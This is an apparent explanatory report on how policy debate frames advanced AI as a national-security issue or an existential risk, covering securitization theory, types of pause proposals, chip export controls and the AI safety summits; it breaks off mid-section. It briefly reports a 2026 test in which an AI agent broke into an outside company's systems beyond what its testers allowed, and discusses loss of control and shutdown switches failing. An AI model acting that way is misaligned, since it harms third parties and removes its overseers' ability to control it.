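# National security, existential risk and calls for a pause: how policy debate frames advanced AI

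## What are the two framings, and what counts as a call for a pause?

Policy debate about advanced artificial intelligence mostly concerns frontier models, which are the most capable at a given time, and the systems that may follow them. Some people treat the technology as a matter of national security. They argue that a hostile state or group could gain an advantage from it, so their country must stay ahead and guard what it has. Others treat it as an existential risk, a possible cause of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. Governments, companies and campaigners use both framings. The choice of framing affects which policies seem reasonable, and especially how people respond to proposals to pause or ban frontier development.

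### What a framing consists of

Communication researchers call a way of presenting an issue a framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Framing promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, and typically several of these together. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign affairs news. Journalists using it singled out civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

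The same four functions separate the two framings of AI:

| Function | National-security framing | Existential-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A hostile state or group takes the lead in AI or uses it against the country | People can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and humanity dies out or loses control for good |
| Cause | Rivals' ambitions, leaks of technology, slowness at home | Systems that pursue goals of their own, and developers who build them without knowing how to control them |
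| Judgement | Falling behind is irresponsible | Building such systems is irresponsible, whoever does it |
| Remedy | Faster development, export controls, tighter security, deterrence | International limits, up to a halt |

The existential-risk column largely follows a manifesto by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on this risk. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses the manifesto alongside two rival texts and finds that it calls for a coordinated international response to either halt AI development or regulate it strictly. Bareis and Ackerl say existential-risk positions treat AI as a potentially autonomous agent that could seize control of critical infrastructure or of all humanity. The columns differ most sharply on this point, because the national-security framing treats AI as a tool and locates the danger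 in other people who hold it.

In 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools on its own, broke into an outside company's computers during a test of its hacking skills. A speaker who frames this as a national security problem asks what an enemy could do with such an agent. The threat comes from foreign intelligence services or criminal groups that might steal the model or build its equal, and the developer may share the blame for its weak defences. This speaker wants to guard the model, restrict access to it, strengthen the country's networks and stay ahead of rivals. A speaker who frames the break-in as an existential risk sees the danger in the agent itself, which went beyond what its testers had allowed, and in a developer that did not foresee this. This speaker wants to stop building more capable agents until somebody can show that people control them. Both remedies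 depend on assumptions beyond the break-in itself. The first speaker assumes that rivals will soon have agents as good, and the second assumes that a stronger agent will be harder to contain than this one.

Entman's main illustration of how presentation alone can change people's choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 lives for certain and the other as having a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same outcomes were described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22 percent chose it. No argument about AI can isolate the effect of wording in this way, because the two AI framings contain different factual claims. A listener who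 changes sides may have found one set of claims more credible.

Speakers also frame an issue by what they leave out. In Entman's account of the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news presented two options, war now or sanctions first with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside this frame, so journalists did not find it newsworthy, few people heard of it and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A pause in AI development can be overlooked in the same way when people discuss only how to win a race.

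A frame does not have to fill all four functions. The existential-risk framing, for example, makes a pause easier to argue for but does not entail one. A scientist who warns only that AI could end humanity has named a problem but no remedy, so some listeners will conclude that development should stop and others that the most careful company should build advanced AI first.

The framing a speaker uses can also differ from what the speaker believes. Entman located frames separately in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, and the frame in one need not match the frame in another. A speaker may talk about China to a defence committee and about extinction to a conference of scientists, and may be sincere both times or neither time. Both framings can appear in the same text. The MIRI manifesto is concerned with extinction, but it acknowledges that governments, militaries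 or laboratories in control of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across most cognitive tasks) would briefly gain immense strategic power.

### Framings in which neither danger comes first

Many participants accept neither description. The other two texts Oldenburg and Papyshev examine are a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees stagnation and regulation as the threat, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which starts from the harm that existing systems do to marginalised communities. Part of the institute's remedy is to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. People can therefore want a system stopped without worrying about extinction. With only one text per camp, the sample shows that these positions exist but not how many people hold them.

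Others begin with jobs or economic development. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, together with 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all fourteen strategies. They rated the emphasis on safety as high only for Nigeria and Morocco, and as low for six countries, including Egypt and Senegal. Discussion of safety was mostly about disinformation, privacy, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and labour market disruption, with little attention to risks from increasingly capable frontier systems. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the priority on development when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

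The ratings rest on the two authors' own reading of public documents, which tend to be aspirational, and language barriers kept some material out. Ratings also depend on the type of document. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its speeches scored low. Still, a few doubtful ratings would not easily explain the uniform result on development. These governments frame the problem as slow adoption, which a halt to frontier development elsewhere would not address.

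### Why a warning is not yet a security policy

Speakers can also use national-security language to claim special powers. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, known as the Copenhagen School, built their theory of securitization around that claim. Securitization means persuading an audience that an issue is a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out its elements, drawing on the school's main book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survival faces an urgent threat to its existence. This is often the state, but it can be an industry, a nation's identity or the climate. If the relevant audience accepts the declaration, the speaker gains legitimacy for measures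 outside the normal rules and procedures of politics.

The Copenhagen School uses "existential" more broadly than the debate about extinction does, and counts a state's loss of sovereignty as existential even if every citizen survives. Both framings of AI can therefore serve as attempts at securitization, one to protect the state and the other to protect humanity. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy that would protect humankind partly through mutual restraint between states. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 forum post, criticizes an essay that treats AI as a national-security contest. It draws on later work by Sears to argue that efforts to protect humanity tend to fail once states treat the same danger as a national one. The argument rests on twentieth-century cases, and the causation is open to doubt because governments that already distrust each other are likely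 both to speak of national security and to fail at restraint.

In an early version of the theory, a speech was nearly enough to make an issue a security problem. *Securitization and Desecuritization* (Wæver, 1995) held that a representative of the state who says "security" thereby claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary, and that an issue is a security problem when elites declare it one. The 1998 book added that the audience must accept the declaration, which on its own is only a "securitizing move". *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) lists three steps in a successful case: the identification of an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between the parties as the actor breaks free of rules that otherwise bind it. It notes that anyone may attempt the first step, but that in practice success depends largely on power.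 The same warning about AI can therefore have very different results depending on whether a campaigner or a president gives it.

Acceptance is the weak point of the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the literature, reports that several scholars complain the Copenhagen School never specified how an observer would recognise acceptance. A change in policy might be a sign of it, but policies change by degrees. Different audiences may also respond differently. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win the public's moral support but obtained Parliament's formal agreement, and the invasion went ahead. Supporters of an AI pause could instead have a majority in the polls but fail to get the legislature's agreement.

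The same problem arises between countries. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that the success of the American effort to present European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a threat depends on whether European firms, publics and policymakers accept that account over their own commercial experience. The paper is conceptual and does not measure whether they do. Governments can also agree on a word while disagreeing about the policy measure. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur near one another in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The term closest to "safety" was "health" in the European Union's documents and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese documents, the word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability". Part of the contrast may come from differences in document type,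 since the collection includes a European statute, an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative.

A pause need not be an exceptional measure. It stays within normal politics, in the Copenhagen sense, if a legislature debates it, passes it by ordinary procedure and leaves it open to challenge in court, however grave the danger its sponsors describe. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* favours roughly this approach for AI policy in general, with risks managed through conventional policymaking and without routine appeals to threat.

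### Five proposals that debate runs together

In the strict sense, a call for a pause is a demand that developers temporarily stop work on models above some threshold, with a date or condition for restarting. Four other proposals are often called pauses too. The terms given here are the usual ones, though individual texts vary.

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who enforces it | What ends it |
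|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Development of models above a threshold; older models stay in use | Months, or until developers meet a condition | Companies by agreement, or governments | The date or the condition |
| Ban | Development of a whole class of system, such as superintelligence | No planned end | Governments, by law or treaty | Repeal |
| Pacing | Nothing entirely; capabilities grow more slowly | As long as the parties keep to it | Companies, with or without outside inspectors; possibly governments | A decision to speed up again |
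| Kill-switch requirement | Nothing at first; later, a particular system in an emergency | A standing duty; each shutdown lasts as long as the emergency | A regulator checks that developers can slow, suspend or shut down their systems | Repeal ends the duty; clearance ends a shutdown |
| Halt to data-centre construction | New building or new permits; existing centres keep running | Until a date or until new rules apply | Local, regional or national authorities | The date or the new rules |

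The hardest parts of a pause to define are its threshold and the condition for ending it. Officials can base the threshold on the computing power used in a training run, which they can check in advance, but developers may find ways to get more capability from the same computing power. A threshold based on capability is more closely tied to the danger, but nobody can fully measure a model's abilities until it exists. A condition such as "until the systems are safe" requires someone to decide when it has been met. Developers could end the pause whenever they wished if the decision were theirs, while requiring certainty from whoever decides may mean the pause never ends.

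That last case is close to a ban. A prohibition that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is controllable has an end condition, as a pause does, but nobody knows when that condition will be met or whether it can be. Campaigners may call it a ban to stress its weight or a pause to make it sound moderate. The practical difference is who must act for development to resume. A pause with a fixed end date expires unless somebody renews it.

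Pacing is less restrictive than a pause but harder to verify. An inspector can see whether a large training run is under way, but cannot tell whether a company has slowed down without knowing how fast it would otherwise have gone. Agreed intervals between models or a cap on the growth of computing power would give the inspector something to measure.

The kill-switch requirement is the proposal furthest from a pause, because developers who comply may keep building ever more capable models at full speed. It concerns the means to stop one system, while the similar-sounding "off switch" that recurs in MIRI's manifesto stands for oversight of AI development as a whole. The requirement also depends on the switch still working when someone needs it, which is doubted by people who fear loss of control, a situation in which nobody can correct or stop the system.

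A halt to data-centre construction limits a resource for AI but does not restrict the models themselves. Companies can keep training on the chips they have or build in another jurisdiction, so the effect on frontier development comes late and may be small. Supporters of a halt may care about electricity bills, water or noise and have no view on extinction, so counting them as supporters of a pause would overstate how many people want one.

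## How did advanced AI come to be treated as a national-security issue?

Journalists and foreign-policy writers described AI as a race several years before governments did in official documents. The official record starts with a Chinese plan from 2017. American officials cited the plan's main goal when they asked for more spending on AI, and again when they restricted chip exports.

### From a Chinese plan to American export controls

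China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The council described AI as a new focus of international competition and claimed that the major developed countries were already pursuing it to protect their national security, so China had to seize the initiative. It wanted China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted the military and civilian sectors to share research results and resources.

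Much of the plan was about economic growth, an ageing population and public services. The council admitted that China lagged in basic theory and high-end chips, and it asked for AI laws and a capacity to assess AI security by 2025. A foreign reader could quote the text as evidence of either an industrial policy or a bid for military power. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that Chinese technology companies had spent heavily on AI well before the government set targets. The bureaucracy then began to support a much broader effort.

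Other governments followed quickly. In 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

In August 2018 the United States Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through its annual defence act (CRA, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security*). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. The other thirteen members included the head of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google.

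The commission published its final report in March 2021. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and that they took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. NSCAI's *Final Report* asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached 32 billion dollars in 2026. It also called for armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, export controls with allies on the machines that make advanced chips, and a lead of at least two chip generations over China. It rejected a global ban on AI-enabled weapons as neither feasible nor in America's interest at the time, but it wanted Russia and China to promise that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

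The commission could only make recommendations. Schmidt and Work had suggested perhaps 35 billion dollars to revive American chip manufacturing, and in July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided 52 billion dollars for manufacturing and research. By then a chip shortage had stopped car production lines, which gave Congress another reason to act, so nobody can say how much the commission contributed.

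The commission's goal of a two-generation lead did not last long. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan said that the old approach of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" no longer suited the times, and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*).

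Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted chip exports to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by saying that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. One official, Thea Rozman Kendler, also cited China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Exporters now needed a licence to send the most powerful computing chips to China, to supply a Chinese supercomputer, or to equip factories in China making logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer. Americans also needed a licence to help these factories. Officials would by default refuse licences to equip Chinese-owned ones. Ambrose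 (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that firms had to suspend some activities in China at once unless they obtained exemptions.

The stated reasons were military, but the restrictions reached civilian buyers too. Until then, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the United States had blocked chip exports when the chips were likely to serve military purposes, or when a sale would mean losing an advantage in commercial technology that armed forces might use. Now it wanted the widest possible lead. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that officials themselves tied the new rules to Sullivan's phrase at a briefing on 13 October. China Daily (2022), a Chinese state newspaper, used the same phrase to criticise US officials and accused Washington of turning technology into a weapon before anyone had put it to use.

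American officials had a reasonable case for controls that reach beyond military buyers. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, a general-purpose technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to separate. A licensing officer cannot tell whether a chip will train a translation service or a targeting system, so a rule confined to military buyers would be easy to evade. But officials can use the same reasoning to defend almost any restriction on commercial AI as a security measure.

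### The safety institutes and the Action Plan of 2025

In 2025 the national-security framing reached bodies that governments had founded for AI safety. Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

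The institute kept its staff and its main task, testing models. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. He had already argued in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* that rapid progress in machine learning mattered to states because it could create instability.

In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Although the new name doesn't mention security, Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign adversaries' AI systems. He also wanted it to defend American companies against foreign regulation he considered unnecessary. The British change mostly dropped social harms from the agenda, while the American one also gave the testers a role in promoting the industry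 they test.

In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and asked for a plan to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. His advisers published it in July as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. They wrote that the United States had to win the AI race as it had won the space race, a comparison the NSCAI had rejected in 2021. They recommended removing federal rules that slow AI down, speeding up permits for data centres, steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws, selling American AI to allies and tightening the controls on chips for rivals. They also recommended that the renamed centre test frontier models for national-security risks and that the government fund research on controlling AI systems. The plan was not a law, and it first took effect through three executive orders that Trump signed the day it was published,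 on data-centre permits, AI exports and the models that federal agencies may buy.

The national-security framing did not always prevail. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, after supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### How common is the language of a race?

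The official documents don't show how widely people outside government spoke this way. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure this in the press. They searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 American news sources, published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then searched these for key terms belonging to four frames. For the Competition frame, for example, "AI" had to appear within 20 characters of a word such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik".

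| Frame | What it describes | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | AI development as a race between governments or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | AI replaces human labour | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI brings great wealth | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons choose and attack targets without supervision | 480 | 0.2% |

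Competition was the most common frame, occurring about as often in 2020 as the other three combined. Its share of AI articles had peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan, so the plan cannot have started the talk of a race. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four frames. Imbrie and colleagues say these articles used no identifiable frame at all, and give plain financial reporting as an example. A search for four sets of key terms cannot show this, because an article can present AI as, for example, a threat to privacy without using any of the terms.

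The count also overstates how often journalists treated AI as a contest between states. The Competition frame includes rivalry between companies, and the source that used it most, with 380 occurrences, was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. PR Newswire and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for about 30 percent of the frame's occurrences, so much of what was counted as talk of a race was companies promoting themselves. The data end in 2020, before the chip controls and before chatbots made AI a daily news subject.

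*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* covers fewer texts and reads them more closely. It examines 25 American "speech acts", meaning official documents and public statements by people or organisations with the authority to shape debate. The texts came from the government, technical and scientific groups, CNN and *The New York Times*. Its two authors marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization", and counted which codes appeared together.

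One study found that government bodies talked about AI and security in two ways. Threat-based language names an opponent, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk-based language describes dangers that may come from many sources and calls for precautions, monitoring and regulation. The report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a clear example of threat-based language, with 696 references to China. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings in the report and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In Biden's 2023 executive order, "militarization" made up 1.60 percent and "regulation" 20.32 percent.

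*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* offers two explanations for the contrast. The first is that each body writes according to its mandate, so a national security commission focuses on enemies and a White House office on rules. The second is that threat-based texts mostly date from Trump's first term and risk-based ones from Biden's presidency. The paper calls the evidence for the second explanation inconclusive, and it may be weaker than the paper suggests. The paper dates the NSCAI report to 2019, when the commission had published only interim work. If the coded text was the final report, it appeared under Biden. A 2020 text with an even stronger military emphasis, in which "militarization" made up 43.7 percent of the codings, came from the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, not the president. Mandates explain these cases better, but a sample of 25 hand-picked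 texts can't properly separate the two explanations.

Other researchers considered what effects such language might have. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. They warned that competitors could have reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict could grow. They accepted that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its goals. But they worried that it could make matters worse, and looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. Holland Michel (2023), writing for the British institute Chatham House, listed the race among states as one of four assumptions that AI policy accepts too readily.

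These warnings rest on reasoning about incentives. To test them, someone would have to show that a company or agency skipped a precaution it would have taken if it had not believed a rival was close.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

The White House invited public comments before it wrote the Action Plan, and the leading AI companies submitted theirs in March 2025. Abiri (2025) quotes these submissions at length in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, but he chose quotations that support his argument that companies and politicians use the race with China to justify dismantling safety rules.

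| Company | Security argument | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030"; state AI laws could undermine national security | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, relief from a patchwork of state laws, classified intelligence about threats |
| Google | The country is in a "global AI competition" that policy decisions will settle | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
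| Anthropic | China is building powerful systems with civilian and military uses; authoritarian governments are courting American AI companies | Federal capacity to assess any powerful AI system quickly, more energy for AI, fewer barriers to rapid deployment |

OpenAI's date of 2030 is the target year in China's 2017 plan. The company also asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted material and called this a matter of national security. That request stretches the national-security argument to cover a dispute that is mainly about whether AI companies must pay authors and publishers.

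Abiri treats the three submissions as essentially the same request for lighter regulation. This fits OpenAI and Google better than Anthropic, which also wanted officials to be able to test its own and its competitors' models. A company can use the security argument to ask for more government involvement as well as less.

### Military stakes, bureaucratic interest or profit?

Officials usually explain why they treat advanced AI as a national-security issue by pointing to what it can do for armed forces. In 2019, when this framing was taking hold in Washington, these military uses were still mostly a forecast. *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* concluded then that AI had few strategic effects by itself and mattered because it could strengthen other things, such as cyber operations, robotics and guided missiles. If military stakes drive the framing, officials should sound more alarmed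 after demonstrations of military capability than after speeches or elections, and they should accept losses to their own country's industry. The chip controls are good evidence that they accept such losses, since the controls cost American chip firms business in China and those firms' commercial interests therefore cannot explain them.

Bureaucratic interest is harder to test as an explanation. Agencies that frame AI as a threat may gain money and authority, and the study of speech acts found threat-based language mainly in defence and security bodies. But people whose job is to look for enemies would talk that way even if they didn't care about their budgets. A better test is an office whose official purpose changes while the evidence stays the same. The British institute comes close, because its scientists learned nothing new about AI when it was renamed. The new name reflected what ministers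 wanted to stress, which need not have had anything to do with security agencies' budgets. Researchers could also check whether agencies raise the alarm mostly before budget decisions, and whether they ever report that a threat has shrunk.

A company's support for a security measure is better evidence of sincerity when the measure would cost it money. OpenAI and Google asked for things that would save them trouble and expense, so their submissions don't show whether they believed what they wrote. Anthropic's proposal for government testing is slightly better evidence, though a company that already tests its models may not mind if its competitors have to do the same. Google's motives for changing its position on weapons are also unclear. In 2018 it pledged not to use AI for them, but by February 2025 it had quietly dropped the pledge, and its executives wrote that democracies should lead in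 AI. Defence contracts had become more attractive in the meantime, but AI had also become more useful to armies. Records of private lobbying would help establish what companies believe, as would a comparison of what the same company tells Washington and Brussels.

American lobbying cannot fully explain this framing, because Chinese leaders talk in much the same way. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's leadership, that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. When Chinese regulators issued their final rules on generative AI in July 2023, they kept strict controls on content but dropped a licensing requirement from the draft. Abiri interprets this as the same decision to regulate less in order to move faster, but concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and revised drafts.

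Several members of the NSCAI worked for companies that sell cloud computing, and the commission recommended that the government pay for more of it. The commission also warned that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. That claim was easy to check, and the dependence was real regardless of who profited from the warning.

There are good reasons to treat advanced AI as a national-security issue. China's government declared in its AI plan that it wanted a first-mover advantage in AI and meant to use it for national defence. *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (Klumpp and Hensing, 2024) argues that pursuing technological supremacy is a reasonable way for the United States to protect itself, despite the drawbacks, and would work best in cooperation with allies. Security agencies also already have budgets, secret intelligence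 about foreign AI programmes, and weapons experts who can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous. A new civilian regulator would need years to acquire these.

Measures against a rival sometimes protect everyone. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a rule that makes companies guard the weights of their best models, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. Officials might impose the rule to stop Chinese spies, but it would also keep the models from terrorists. Similarly, states first closed their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security, and only later negotiated a treaty to give up such weapons. The paper also says that treating AI as a national-security issue can lead governments to militarise it, neglect precautions or even attack a rival's data centres before the rival gains a decisive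 lead. It argues that much depends on whether officials worry more about dangers that every state shares, such as AI-designed pathogens, or about a rival getting ahead.

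## How did extinction risk enter policy debate, and does it crowd out other harms?

The warning that AI could end humanity took years to reach officials. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on existential risks, published an open letter whose signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The four-paragraph letter was mostly hopeful. The signatories asked for research rather than restrictions, and wrote that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty if researchers learned to avoid its pitfalls. An accompanying twelve-page research agenda raised the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems, but also covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people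 who thought one-sided press coverage was harming the field.

Governments were slow to take up the idea of extinction risk from AI. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that American and European official documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. This changed within a few months in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, a week later campaigners published a letter calling for a pause, and in early May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI.

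### From the Statement on AI Risk to Bletchley

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. In a single sentence of 22 words, it states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the statement didn't specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do so. People who wanted a halt could therefore sign it together with people who were building the systems.

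Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories to an open letter warning that AI could cause human extinction. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signatories from outside the field included Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), Fortune noted that nobody from Meta had signed, and asked McKibben whether he was drawing attention away from the climate. He answered that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and that he hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

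Headlines differed on who was issuing the warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributed it to "Top AI Scientists", while Roose's headline in *The New York Times* attributed it to industry leaders. On the same day, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Politicians were more respectful. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

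On 13 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the whole sentence on extinction risk to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She used it to introduce three proposals: quick adoption of the AI Act (the European Union's law on AI), a scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change, and help for innovation, including access to European supercomputers for start-ups. None of the three was designed specifically for extinction risk. She also used the national-security framing in the speech, calling a European edge in critical technologies a national-security imperative.

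Sunak's government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control of the most capable models, but does not use the word "extinction". The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, and called all of these issues critically important. They promised research, testing and further meetings, but set no limit on development.

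### What replaced extinction risk in Paris

Fifteen months later the series of summits reached Paris, where the French government renamed it the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a change in both scale and subject. The British had capped attendance at 100 people, while the French invited more than 1,000. President Emmanuel Macron talked about innovation and announced investment commitments of more than 109 billion euros. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed his speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation.

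The draft joint statement that the Council of the European Union circulated, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists different priorities: digital divides, open and trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, labour markets, the environment and international cooperation. CSIS reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed, including China, while the United States and Britain refused. The United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Britain wanted more on national security, and within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

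Economic opportunity therefore replaced extinction risk in the speeches, and development and sustainability replaced it in the statement. The subject did not disappear entirely. The draft commends the Bletchley summit and says the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", although CSIS says the concept of AI safety seemed to have vanished from the official documents. Bengio had published the first International AI Safety Report a week earlier, and speakers discussed loss of control at length, though at side events rather than on the main stage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

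### Does talk of extinction divert attention from present harms?

The best-known objection to the existential-risk framing, that it distracts people from more pressing issues, is older than the Statement. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already worried that stories about superintelligence, though important, could have this effect. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday "when AI poses risks today", and called the talk fearmongering. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

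Four researchers, including Blake Richards, explained in the magazine *Noema* how warnings about extinction could crowd out other harms. People and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A dramatic warning can therefore pull a whole debate towards one subject even if nobody has decided that the others matter less. This version of the argument is hard to dismiss, because a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for biased hiring software.

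Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. According to CNN (2023), he added that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as focusing only on them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had argued that the harms AI already does to society can make other existential risks worse. If that is right, some work to reduce present harms would also reduce existential risk.

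*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the objection step by step. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the interest and investment, which then caused the worries about extinction. It also questions why more investment would have to distract anyone. These are good points, but they show only that critics have not proved their case. Two pieces of research have tried to measure whether attention moves from one harm to another.

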